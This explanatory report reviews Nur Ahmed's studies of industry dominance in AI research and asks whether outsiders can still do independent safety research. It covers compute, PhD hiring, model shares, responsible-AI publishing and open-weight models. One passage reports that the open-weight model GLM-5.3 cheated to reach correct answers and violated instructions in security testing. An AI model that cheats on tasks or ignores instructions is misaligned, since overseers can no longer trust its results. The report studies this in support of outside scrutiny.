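# Nur Ahmed's findings on industry dominance of AI research and what they mean for independent safety research

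## What Ahmed measured: computing power, people and models

Private companies have overtaken universities in AI computing power, researchers and leading models, mostly since 2012. Until the early 2000s, the two sides split the field fairly evenly, according to Brian Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. Much of the evidence for the shift comes from Nur Ahmed, a professor of strategy at the University of Arkansas. People who worry about whether outsiders can still check what AI companies build often quote his numbers.

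Ahmed studied computer science, worked as a software engineer at Samsung and then took a doctorate in strategy at the Ivey Business School in Canada. He did his best-known work on industry dominance of AI research as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. He has since studied how much companies publish on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI, as in Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*.

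In this report, an AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training means feeding the model examples and adjusting the parameters until its outputs improve. Compute is the computing power used to train, run or study a model. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for video games that also suit this kind of arithmetic. A benchmark is a standard test for scoring models, such as a fixed set of photographs to label. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, though its training data and code may stay private.

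### The 2020 study: who gained from deep learning

Ahmed's first paper on the subject, *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), examines which organisations gained and which lost when deep learning took over AI research in the 2010s. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. (Computer scientists publish much of their research at conferences rather than in journals.) Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the other 47 covered fields such as algorithms, mobile computing and human-computer interaction. They sorted the papers by the authors' employers: 46 technology companies on the Fortune Global 500 list, other companies, and universities in tiers according to the QS World University Rankings.

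Companies might have published more in every branch of computer science for unrelated reasons, so the researchers could not learn much from a simple before-and-after count. They needed an event that nobody had prepared for and that affected AI but left the other fields mostly alone. They chose the 2012 round of ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs. AlexNet, a deep learning model trained on GPUs, won with results that surprised even specialists. After that, access to GPUs mattered much more in AI.

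The next problem was to estimate what the AI conferences would have looked like without that shock. The usual tool, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups were moving in parallel beforehand, and Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm that. They used the generalised synthetic control method instead, which builds an artificial comparison for each AI conference. It works roughly like this:

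1. Take the 47 non-AI conferences and extract the trends that run through them over the whole period.
2. Use each AI conference's record before 2012 to estimate how strongly it followed each of those trends.
3. Carry the trends forward past 2012 with the same strengths. The result is a prediction of how many papers a given group would have had at that conference if the shock had never come.
4. Subtract the prediction from the real number, and average the gap over the ten AI conferences and the years from 2012 on.

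In symbols, the model is

$$P_{ct} = a_c + g_t + b\,N_{ct} + \sum_k s_{ck} T_{kt} + D_{ct} E_{ct} + \text{noise}$$

where $P_{ct}$ is the number of papers that a group (elite universities, say) had at conference $c$ in year $t$. The terms $a_c$ and $g_t$ absorb fixed differences between conferences and between years, and $N_{ct}$, the total number of papers at the conference, adjusts for its size with weight $b$. Each shared trend is a $T_{kt}$, and $s_{ck}$ is the strength with which conference $c$ follows it. The switch $D_{ct}$ equals 1 for AI conferences from 2012 on and 0 otherwise, so $E_{ct}$ is the effect of interest.

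The large technology companies came out with about 44 more papers per conference per year than the synthetic comparison predicts. Universities in the top 50 had about 40 more. Mid-tier universities, those ranked 201 to 300, had about 14 fewer, and the tier from 301 to 500 had 5 to 6 fewer. (One sentence in the paper puts the mid-tier loss at 8, but the table and the introduction both have 14.)

In the first finding, 50 elite universities gained nearly as much as 46 large technology companies, while universities further down the rankings lost out, so the divide was not between industry and academia.

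How much further down depends on the counting rule. In the main analysis, a paper counts in full for every group with at least one author, so a joint paper by Google and Stanford adds one to both groups' totals. As a check, Ahmed and Wahed also divided each paper equally among its authors, then split each author's share equally among that author's employers. Under this rule, an author who works at New York University and Facebook and writes a paper with one colleague adds a quarter of a paper to each employer's count.

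| Group | Change, full credit for any author | Change, divided credit |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear effect | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear effect | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

When credit for joint papers is divided, the gains at the top shrink by half and every tier below the top 50 loses ground. The gains shrink because so much of the growth came from joint work. Papers by companies alone rose by only 8 per conference per year, while papers they wrote with universities rose by 41. Companies' joint papers with top-50 universities rose by 26, and those with universities ranked 301 to 500 by 4. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that the companies provided compute and private data, while the elite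 universities provided people who knew how to make deep learning work.

These estimates are averages over eight years, and the effect was small at first. For the technology companies, the gap was modest until about 2014 and reached around 180 papers per conference in 2019. A negative estimate means fewer papers than the synthetic comparison predicts, so a university with a negative estimate may still be publishing more AI papers than it used to.

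The pattern held up well when Ahmed and Wahed tested it. They found no effect on the technology companies' papers when they treated software engineering conferences as if the shock had hit them. They also found no effect when they pretended the shock had come in 2009. The results were similar with the 2011 university rankings, which deep learning could not yet have influenced. With the US News rankings, the elite universities' gain fell to 19 papers and the estimate of the lowest tier's loss became too uncertain to support a conclusion, but the mid-tier loss stayed at about 15.

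The explanation for the pattern is less well supported. Ahmed and Wahed attribute it partly to unequal access to computing power among AI researchers, which they named the "compute divide". But the 2012 contest also raised the value of large datasets and of people with deep learning experience, and companies had more of those too. To isolate the effect of compute, Ahmed and Wahed took OpenAI's yearly estimates of the compute used for the best-known models. As that figure rose, companies published more papers at AI conferences, elite universities published slightly more, and universities below the top 100 published fewer. However, the OpenAI series has only one value per year, the same for every organisation, so anything else that grew quickly after 2012 could produce the same correlation.

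Their other evidence is the wording of abstracts at AAAI, a large AI conference, between 2012 and 2018. They scored terms by how often each group used them, giving less weight to terms that everyone uses. Companies used more deep learning terms, and both companies and elite universities mentioned GPUs more than lower-tier universities did. The lower-tier universities wrote more about computational cost and older methods, such as support vector machines. Researchers short of compute would be likely to write about these topics, but so would researchers with few colleagues trained in deep learning.

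Ahmed and Wahed also concede that their estimate of the effect in AI would be too large if companies had moved their publishing into AI from other computer science fields, because the comparison conferences would have lost company papers. They answer that companies had been publishing less research in general, which makes a surge in AI more striking. That is a fair point about motive, but it doesn't remove the bias from the estimate.

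### The 2023 article, measure by measure

In 2023 Ahmed and Wahed published a short article in *Science* with Neil Thompson, a research scientist at MIT. MIT IDE introduced it as "provocative" in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. The article compares industry with academia using simple measures of what goes into AI research and what comes out. It doesn't use a synthetic comparison or separate universities by tier. The three researchers' policy conclusion is that public-interest alternatives to commercial AI may become scarce.

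In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs went to industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. The team's follow-up essay for Brookings, *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, traces the figures to the Computing Research Association, which surveys doctoral departments in the United States and Canada every year. Companies hired between 30% and 40% of life science PhDs over the same period.

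Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) uses the same survey but gives a lower number for 2020: 60.2% to industry, 24.0% to academia and 2.0% to government. Those shares add up to 86.2%, and 60.2 is about 70% of 86.2, so Ahmed's percentage evidently leaves out everyone who did not take a job in one of the three sectors in North America, including the 32 graduates who went abroad that year. Neither number is wrong, but Ahmed's is a share of a smaller group than "70% of AI PhDs" suggests. Not every department answers the survey, and Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* gives response rates between 61% and 83% since 2004. The data cover only each year's new graduates in two countries, so they can't show where AI researchers in general work, or what happened in Europe or China.

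Companies' hiring of AI professors from American universities rose eightfold after 2006, far faster than the total number of computer science research faculty. The chart in *Science* sets 2006 equal to 1, so it doesn't show how few people were involved. In a separate study, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022), Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn profiles for North American AI professors who left wholly or partly for business. They found 211 over fifteen years, including one in 2004 and 40 each in 2017 and 2018. Seventy of the 211 kept a university post, and 62 founded start-ups.

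Few professors left, but losing them could still hurt universities because their work was widely cited. In Gofman and Jin's sample, the departing professors accounted for around 5% of the citations to AI professors at their universities between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19% by 2018. However, Inside Higher Ed reported on a study from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which disputes that companies are poaching computer science faculty on a large scale. According to the study, universities generally succeed when they try to hire AI faculty, and teachers are in short supply because universities create too few posts while enrolments soar. The eightfold rise is compatible with this account because it measures only the growth in departures and doesn't count the people universities hired in the meantime.

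**Compute.** Nobody has a full record of how much compute each research group uses, so Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson counted model parameters instead. In 2021, industry models tested on ImageNet were on average 29 times larger than academic ones.

How much more compute it takes to train a model 29 times larger depends on the amount of training data. Suppose, with every number invented except the 29, that a university lab trains an image model with 100 million parameters on one million pictures, and a company trains one with 2.9 billion parameters. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. If the company uses the same million pictures, it needs about 29 times as much compute as the university. But a larger model generally needs more data to make good use of its size, as the Brookings essay notes. If the company also uses 29 times as many pictures,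 it needs 29 × 29, or about 841 times as much compute.

The parameter ratio could therefore greatly understate the compute gap. It could instead overstate the gap, because a few very large models can raise an average and because some designs use only part of their parameters on any one input. The ratio also covers only image recognition.

Academics seem to build small models partly because they lack computing power, not only because small models suit their questions. The *Science* article reports that in Canada, academic demand for GPUs on the national research computing platform grew 25-fold after 2013, and the platform could meet only about 20% of it in recent years. Researchers probably request somewhat more of a subsidised resource than they need, but a preference for small models can't easily explain a shortfall of four-fifths. Ahmed told *Nature* that academics could train models similar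 in size to industry's only with access to a machine like Frontier, a US government supercomputer, as the University of Arkansas recounts in *Walton Professor Featured for Research on AI Development and Public Supercomputing*.

The article has no comparable series for data, the remaining ingredient. It instead gives the example of WhatsApp, whose users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020.

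Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Ahmed's team took the ten biggest models of each year and averaged over three years, so the 96% describes only about thirty models. It is good evidence about who can pay for the largest training runs, but less direct evidence about who has the most capable models, because a smaller model with better data or a better design can outperform a larger one. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) uses a broader count and also finds industry dominant, with nearly 90% of notable models in 2024.

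The share of papers at the leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. The data behind the article cover 115,234 papers and 220,232 authors, according to *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026). This definition of an industry paper is broad enough to include one by nine professors and one Google engineer, and the 2020 study had already found that most of the growth came from joint work of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, applies a stricter rule to those models. It calls a model a collaboration only when at least 30% of the authors come from each side, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). Ahmed and his co-authors report much the same trend under other definitions of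 an industry paper.

In 2020, 62% of papers at the top conferences had no industry author. Outside those conferences, the academic majority is larger. Färber (2023) found that academia produces the vast majority of AI publications, but that papers with a company author get significantly more citations. "Dominance" is a strong word for industry's share of papers, but it fits industry's share of models much better.

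Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson tracked who held the top score on 20 benchmarks, in areas including image recognition, translation and robotics. Before 2017, industry held it 62% of the time, alone or with a university. Since 2020, the share has been 91%. Sentiment analysis, the task of judging the emotional tone of a text, shifted the most. Academia led 77% of the time until 2017, but industry, alone or in collaboration, has led all of the time since 2020.

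The 91% includes records that companies held "alone or in collaboration", so a record shared by a university group and a company counts for industry. The figure therefore doesn't show how often academics took part in the leading work, but it does show that academics working without a company held the lead only 9% of the time. The measure also ignores margins, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a large one. The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. In the Brookings essay, the team compares single years, 26% in 2013 with 90% in 2022, which makes the rise look much steeper than 62% to 91% does.

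**Spending.** The three researchers think industry's spending probably explains its advantage in the other inputs. Industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021. That same year, US government agencies other than defence allocated $1.5 billion, and the European Commission planned to spend €1 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $1.5 billion on its subsidiary DeepMind alone in 2019.

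The ratio of $340 billion to $1.5 billion is well over 200 to 1, but it compares all the companies in the world with part of one government. Stanford HAI's report allows a closer comparison. Private investment in American AI companies was $52.9 billion in 2021, about 35 times the non-defence federal figure, though that money pays for sales staff and offices as well as research. The *Science* article cites an estimate for Europe of 67% private money to 33% public, a ratio of two to one. It compares AI with pharmaceuticals, where companies have paid for roughly half of the research in recent decades and governments and nonprofits have paid for the rest.

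## Does industry dominance weaken outside scrutiny? The argument and the publication record

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson accept that companies can dominate a field without harming the public. Consumers get better products, and academics get free tools such as PyTorch, software for building models. But they worry about what happens when a company's interests differ from the public's. They make this argument in the 2023 *Science* article and in the follow-up essay for Brookings.

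### From resources to scrutiny

In many sciences, universities do the basic research and companies turn it into products. The three researchers doubt that AI will settle into this arrangement, because its basic and applied work overlap too much. They borrow the term "Pasteur's Quadrant" from Donald Stokes, who used it for research that seeks both basic understanding and a practical use. Their example is the transformer, the model design behind ChatGPT. Google researchers invented it in 2017, and companies put it into their own models almost immediately. A company that leads in applied AI therefore steers basic research too. Benchmarks add to this influence because, as Ahmed told MIT Sloan, young academics tend to follow whoever sets the targets.

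Companies also favour profitable work. Drug companies have neglected the diseases of poorer countries, and the three researchers expect similar gaps in AI. They cite a study by Joel Klinger and two colleagues, who found that private-sector researchers concentrate on data- and compute-intensive deep learning at the expense of work on AI's social and ethical consequences and on uses such as health care.

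Outside auditors could catch some of the resulting harm. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, documented gender and racial biases in commercial face recognition systems. But the argument is that academics will struggle to do this if they can't get into industry's systems or afford to build competing ones. Thompson told MIT Sloan that one way to audit a model for fairness is to build a different model and compare the two, which takes resources. Small models are a poor substitute because some abilities seem to appear only once a model is very large, and some faults, such as toxic language and stereotyping, seem to get worse with size. A lab that can train only small models may therefore never see the behaviour it wants to study.

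This last step combines two shortages. To study a large model, an outsider needs either permission to use someone else's or the money to train one. Ahmed's figures on GPUs, model sizes and spending concern the money. If every company opened its models to auditors, those figures would stay the same, but auditing would become much easier. The face recognition case fits this reading, because Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products without having to train their own.

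The policy goal in the *Science* article is fairly modest. Ahmed and his co-authors want academia to have "sufficient capabilities to help audit or monitor industry models" or to build public-interest models as an alternative. They don't ask for it to do any particular share of AI research. In the Brookings essay, they call academia a potential "publicly-minded counterweight" and concede that society doesn't need one where industry's goals match society's.

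The percentages that made Ahmed's work well known measure his concern only indirectly. If industry builds 96% of the largest models, the other 4% might be plenty for auditing or far too little, and the three researchers don't say how much capacity would be enough. Most of the essay's remedies would add resources: public computing and datasets, funding to keep top researchers in universities, and easier immigration for AI specialists. The researchers also recommend giving academics and other public-minded experts access to audit the most consequential systems, which is the only remedy that deals with permission to examine them.

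### Who can train large models, and who shares them

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) develops the argument further. Thompson is a co-author, so the paper isn't independent confirmation, but much of its evidence is new. It examines the quarter of about 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs built around 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams entirely from industry built about 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industry labs alone produced 16 and academic labs alone produced one.

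Many academics turned to studying models that companies had released. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled, to 65. These studies are a form of outside scrutiny, but they cover only the models that companies choose to release.

Besiroglu and colleagues also checked whether companies share less of their work. In a random sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, 94 introduced a new model, and 73% of those came with code. They then estimated how the odds of releasing code change with the share of authors from industry. All-academic teams released code about 81% of the time. The estimated odds for all-industry teams were 22% as high, which implies a rate of about 49%. With only 94 papers, the estimate is very imprecise, and the data are compatible with almost no gap.

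Companies have reasons to test their models, since finding a flaw can make a product more valuable. They can also see how a system behaves with real users. Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that the incentives to test are too weak. Customers can't easily judge the risks, and regulators have trouble writing rules about them. Some harms, such as lower trust in what people read online, fall on society instead of the company. Being first to market is also profitable. Academics can criticise a technology with more detachment, especially if they have tenure. The paper gives the example of a 2021 critique of large language models, which reportedly led to one of its Google authors losing their job.

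Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend that public computing programmes favour research that companies are likely to neglect, including work on safety, security, robustness and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). They would also support open models for problems with little commercial return, such as neglected tropical diseases. To deal with the need for developers' permission, they suggest third-party audits and structured access, where a developer lets researchers work with a model under controls without handing it over.

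### Do companies neglect responsible AI research?

The recommendation is based on the assumption that companies do too little of this kind of work. Ahmed and his co-authors tested a version of that assumption in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, released in May 2024 and revised in January 2026. They use "responsible AI research" to mean research on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI.

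Ahmed and colleagues began with 1,771 companies that held at least one American AI patent and collected their peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022, almost 680,000 in all. For comparison, they collected about 5.3 million papers from 100 leading American universities. To pick out the responsible AI papers, they trained a classifier on 7,355 examples, 930 of them responsible AI papers, mostly from three conferences on AI ethics and fairness (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). A language model called SciBERT scores each paper's abstract, and a second program scores its title and the name of the journal or conference. The abstract counts for 70% of the combined score and the rest for 30%. A paper counts as responsible AI if the combined score is above 50%.

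The team checked 500 classified papers by hand and found 92.4% of the labels correct. But responsible AI papers are rare, so a classifier could miss many of them and still get most labels right. It is also a little worrying that the classifier used the name of the conference, because it might recognise a fairness paper at FAccT more readily than a similar one at a general AI conference, where companies publish more. The researchers repeated the analysis with keywords from experts, searching only titles and abstracts, and again with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the classifier. Both times, companies did proportionately less responsible AI research than universities.

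Only 519 of the 1,771 companies had published any AI research, and 34.5% of those 519 had published at least one responsible AI paper in the thirteen years. In the first version, Ahmed and colleagues reported instead that nearly 90% of the companies with AI patents did no responsible AI research. Both figures seem to come from the same count, since 34.5% of 519 is about 179 companies, or about 10% of 1,771. The 90% figure is much less informative because over 1,200 of those companies published no AI research at all.

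A stricter figure has the same problem. The first version reported that 11.2% of the 519 companies did "substantive" responsible AI research. In a December 2024 summary, Ahmed and colleagues also reported that 3.3% of the 1,771 companies had "meaningful engagement". Both percentages come to about 58 companies.

From 2018 to 2022, between 20% and 23% of the papers at the three responsible AI conferences had an industry author, with no clear trend. At ten general AI conferences, the share rose from 29% to 37%. This is probably the most useful comparison in the study, since it doesn't depend on the classifier or on the size of the conferences. The researchers also counted the companies taking part and found more than 250 at each general conference, compared with 33 at FAccT, 28 at AIES and six at EAAMO. That comparison is much less informative because the general conferences published over 6,000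 papers each in those years, on average, while FAccT published 383.

A low industry share also isn't obviously bad for outside scrutiny. Nearly four-fifths of the papers at the responsible AI conferences had no company author, so they came from outsiders. Some critics have worried instead that companies have too much influence over research on AI ethics.

Ahmed and colleagues searched more than 32 million citations from American patents to scientific papers to see whether companies use responsible AI research in their products. Among papers with industry authors, the patents cited 88 on responsible AI and 7,532 on conventional AI. Among papers with academic authors, they cited 396 on responsible AI and 15,236 on conventional AI.

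These large gaps mean little unless we know how many papers of each kind existed to be cited. Suppose there were 100 responsible AI papers and 4,000 conventional ones, and patents cited 5% of each. The totals would be 5 and 200, even though inventors had treated both kinds alike. Ahmed and colleagues use the same ratio, 2.5 responsible AI papers for every 100 conventional ones, as a reference line when they chart research output. Patents cited 2.6 academic responsible AI papers for every 100 conventional ones, so if academic output is near the reference line, patents cite both kinds at about the same rate. The figure for industry papers is only 1.2 per 100, but companies also write proportionately fewer responsible AI papers, which could explain much or all of the difference.

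A separate search of AI patents found citations to only three responsible AI papers from industry, against 1,438 conventional ones. Those patents end in 2018, the first year of the responsible AI conference papers in the study, so inventors had hardly any time to cite them. Patents can also miss some uses of this work. IBM, for instance, released a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness, which a company can use without patenting anything.

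Half of the 50 most-cited papers at the three responsible AI conferences have an industry author, more than double industry's share of all papers there. Six come from companies alone. Google appears on ten and Microsoft on nine. According to the revised version, IBM, Google and Microsoft publish responsible AI research at rates comparable to elite universities. So a few large companies do a fair amount of influential work, while most others do little or none.

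The topics also differ. Papers written only by company researchers focus more on privacy, fairness algorithms and explaining models' decisions, while those written only by academics focus more on ethics, accountability and human rights. Companies therefore look weakest on social questions and stronger on explainability, which is closer to technical safety research. The two groups used words about preventing harm, including "safety" and "security", at similar rates.

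The 2026 revision is much more cautious than the 2024 version, and its wording fits the evidence better. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues called one finding "alarming" and wrote of an "urgent need" for industry to engage publicly. In the revision, they describe the results as a baseline for future studies and suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including differences in what companies can patent.

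Neither version provides much evidence about AI safety research, which usually means research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, the attempt to make a model behave as its developers intend, and tests for dangerous abilities. The data stop in 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. They exclude work that hasn't been peer reviewed, but AI companies publish much of their safety research on their own websites. The classifier's training examples come mostly from conferences on ethics and fairness, so it may not recognise an alignment paper. The 100 leading companies in the main comparison include ExxonMobil, Pfizer and Rolls-Royce, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

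### Who publishes AI safety research?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers the companies that matter most here. The researchers gathered 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers took most of them from OpenAlex, a public index of research. They collected Anthropic's papers, which OpenAlex lacked, and some of OpenAI's from the companies' websites.

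They then used an OpenAI model, o3-mini, to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias and privacy as well as alignment. They divided the credit for each paper and its citations among its authors' institutions, much as Ahmed and Wahed did in their check.

| Divided credit, 2020 to March 2025 | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
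| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |
| Share of papers on safety and reliability | 16% | 12% |
| Share of papers on high-risk uses and effects | 4% | 6% |

The companies devoted a larger share of their published work to safety than the universities did, the reverse of the pattern in Ahmed's study. The universities still published more safety papers in total, roughly 430 against 245, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. The 16% figure probably overstates safety's share of all the companies' research, because they keep a lot of their work on making models more capable private.

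The last row is closer to Ahmed's worry. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms related to areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Companies had about eight papers on misinformation, against 53 from the universities. The numbers were nearly equal, at 24 and 28, for hallucinations and other errors, which can embarrass a company or get it sued. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if commercial incentives shape the research. But keyword searches are crude (the medical terms were only variants of "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance"), and the difference between 4% and 6% is small, with both groups mostly studying other things.

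Even a company that publishes excellent safety research may leave outsiders unable to check it. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the records of how people use their models and how those models fail, while independent researchers see only fragments. Giving universities more GPUs wouldn't supply the missing records. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give accredited researchers and auditors access to them, with legal protection for those who take part.

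A 2026 count uses a narrower definition of AI safety. For this count, a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences, and classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

The compilers also searched the full texts for names on a list of safety organisations and funders. Google DeepMind authors appeared on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI authors on 74 and Anthropic authors on 51. Together, the three companies appeared on at most about a tenth of the total. MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. The rules for deciding who led a paper were stricter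 for companies, so the order at the top doesn't mean much. About three-quarters of the safety papers had no confirmed link to any organisation or funder on the list, and those papers made up most of the recent growth.

Many people outside the leading AI companies are therefore publishing safety research, at least at conferences. The count excludes preprints, reports and blog posts, where both companies and independent groups put much of their safety work. It also covers research areas very unevenly, with 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, but 55 on tests for dangerous abilities, where access to the most capable models matters a great deal.

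## Can outsiders do safety research without frontier-scale computing?

Ahmed and his co-authors inferred a shortage of compute mostly from model sizes and publication counts. Other researchers have asked whether outsiders need a company's computing budget, or whether they lack something else.

### What researchers say they lack

In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) at CSET, a Georgetown policy centre, put the question to AI researchers in a survey. They collected email addresses for 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021, and added 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. The survey was completed by 410 people and partly answered by another 123, together under 2% of the list. Two-thirds of those who finished worked in academia. Most of the answers date from June 2022, about five months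 before ChatGPT came out.

When respondents considered the project that had contributed most to their field, 90% rated talent, skill or specialised knowledge as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first and about a fifth would buy compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

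Gelles and colleagues asked academic and industry researchers about their most compute-intensive project of the previous five years. Academics had spent much less money on compute, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.200), meaning that if the sectors used the same amount, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in five. Gelles and colleagues trust GPU-hours more than spending because universities often use machines they have already paid for and get discounts on rented ones. However, an old chip does less work in an hour than a new one, and they concede that academics may be using cheaper GPUs.

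None of this contradicts Ahmed's finding that industry builds 96% of the largest models, because his figure describes about thirty models and the survey describes ordinary projects. The survey's highest option was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours", so a project that used 600,000 hours looked the same as one that used 60 million. Suppose, as an invented example, that each sector has 10,000 researchers who use about 1,000 GPU-hours on their biggest project, except for ten people at companies who use 50 million. A survey of 120 people in industry would probably miss all ten and make the sectors look equal, even though companies had trained all of the largest models.

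Some of the survey responses support Ahmed. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to report that their compute needs had outgrown their access over the previous two years (p = 0.004). About three-quarters of all respondents had revised projects at least sometimes because they lacked compute. The people who used the most compute worried most about having enough in future, and heavy users in academia worried more than any other group. Outsiders who want to train large models or study their internals probably belong in that group.

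Everyone on the list of addresses had published at a leading venue or had an AI job, so the list also left out anyone whom the cost of compute had already kept out of the field. And researchers tend to pick projects they have enough compute for. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who does this could truthfully report that a lack of compute rarely stops them, even if it has shaped their choice of every project.

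In mid-2022, compute probably wasn't the main constraint on typical American AI research. That is weak evidence about research on frontier models, and it is more than four years old. Survey respondents also expected compute to matter less over time, with 59% strongly agreeing that it had driven the past decade's progress and 40% that it would drive the next decade's.

But if talent is what projects need most, Ahmed's figures on people deserve more attention than those on model size. Giving universities more GPUs does little to keep new PhDs from leaving for industry. Gelles and colleagues also warn that free compute might go mainly to researchers who already use a lot of it, which could widen the gap among academics. When asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute.

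### Downloading a strong model instead of training one

Since the survey, open-weight models have removed one of the main reasons for outsiders to train large models. Researchers can download a model, examine its inner workings and retrain it to see what changes. They can also keep a fixed copy that the developer can't later withdraw.

These models are also fairly close to the best ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

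Part of the 93-day lag built up after Kimi's release. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Several earlier flagship releases were also two to six months behind at launch, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about four months.

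The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters a lot to people who test for dangerous abilities. As of October 2026, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

GLM-5.3 is also an example of a strong model whose safety outsiders can study without having to train it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, tested the model and found that it had cheated to get correct answers and violated instructions. In separate tests, the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks.

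Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson worried that researchers who could train only small models would never see the faults that appear in large ones. Open weights let researchers see many of those faults, but a few months late. That delay is tolerable for a lot of safety research, since a conference paper often takes longer to write and publish. It is much less tolerable when testing whether a model can break into computer networks, because the public may already have been using a closed model with the same ability for half a year.

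Free models still need hardware to run, and cheaper hardware limits a lab to weaker models. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that runs on a single server scores about ten points below the top on a general index of ability, and the best that runs on a single GPU scores 23 points below. A poorly funded lab therefore studies a weaker model than a rich lab does, but it needs far less money than it would to train its own.

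**Open weights without training data or code.** In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture for Harvard's AI safety course, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Some models are fully open, such as OLMo from the nonprofit institute Ai2. But Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with all the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Suppose a researcher wants to know why GLM-5.3 cheats. It might have learned from examples of cheating, or Z.ai might have rewarded correct answers without checking how the model reached them. With only the weights, the researcher can test possible explanations but can't check them against the training data and code.

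Companies may also have much stronger models than any they have released. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became public and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Outsiders are therefore more than 93 days behind the models that companies use internally, and nobody outside can say how much more.

A company that sells access to a model usually adds safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, which outsiders can't inspect by downloading another developer's model. For example, a university couldn't learn from studying Kimi whether OpenAI would notice if one of its own models misbehaved.

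This research depends on companies continuing to give their models away, and the supply now comes largely from China. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, had open weights, and Mozilla reports that seven of those eight were Chinese. Governments could also interfere. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban that summer and decided against it. If the supply stopped, researchers would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

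### Work that needs no giant cluster

Some researchers see little point in competing with companies on scale. Eight respondents to the Georgetown survey wrote comments doubting that a national AI resource should focus on compute, and one thought that "a ton of research" could be done at much smaller scales.

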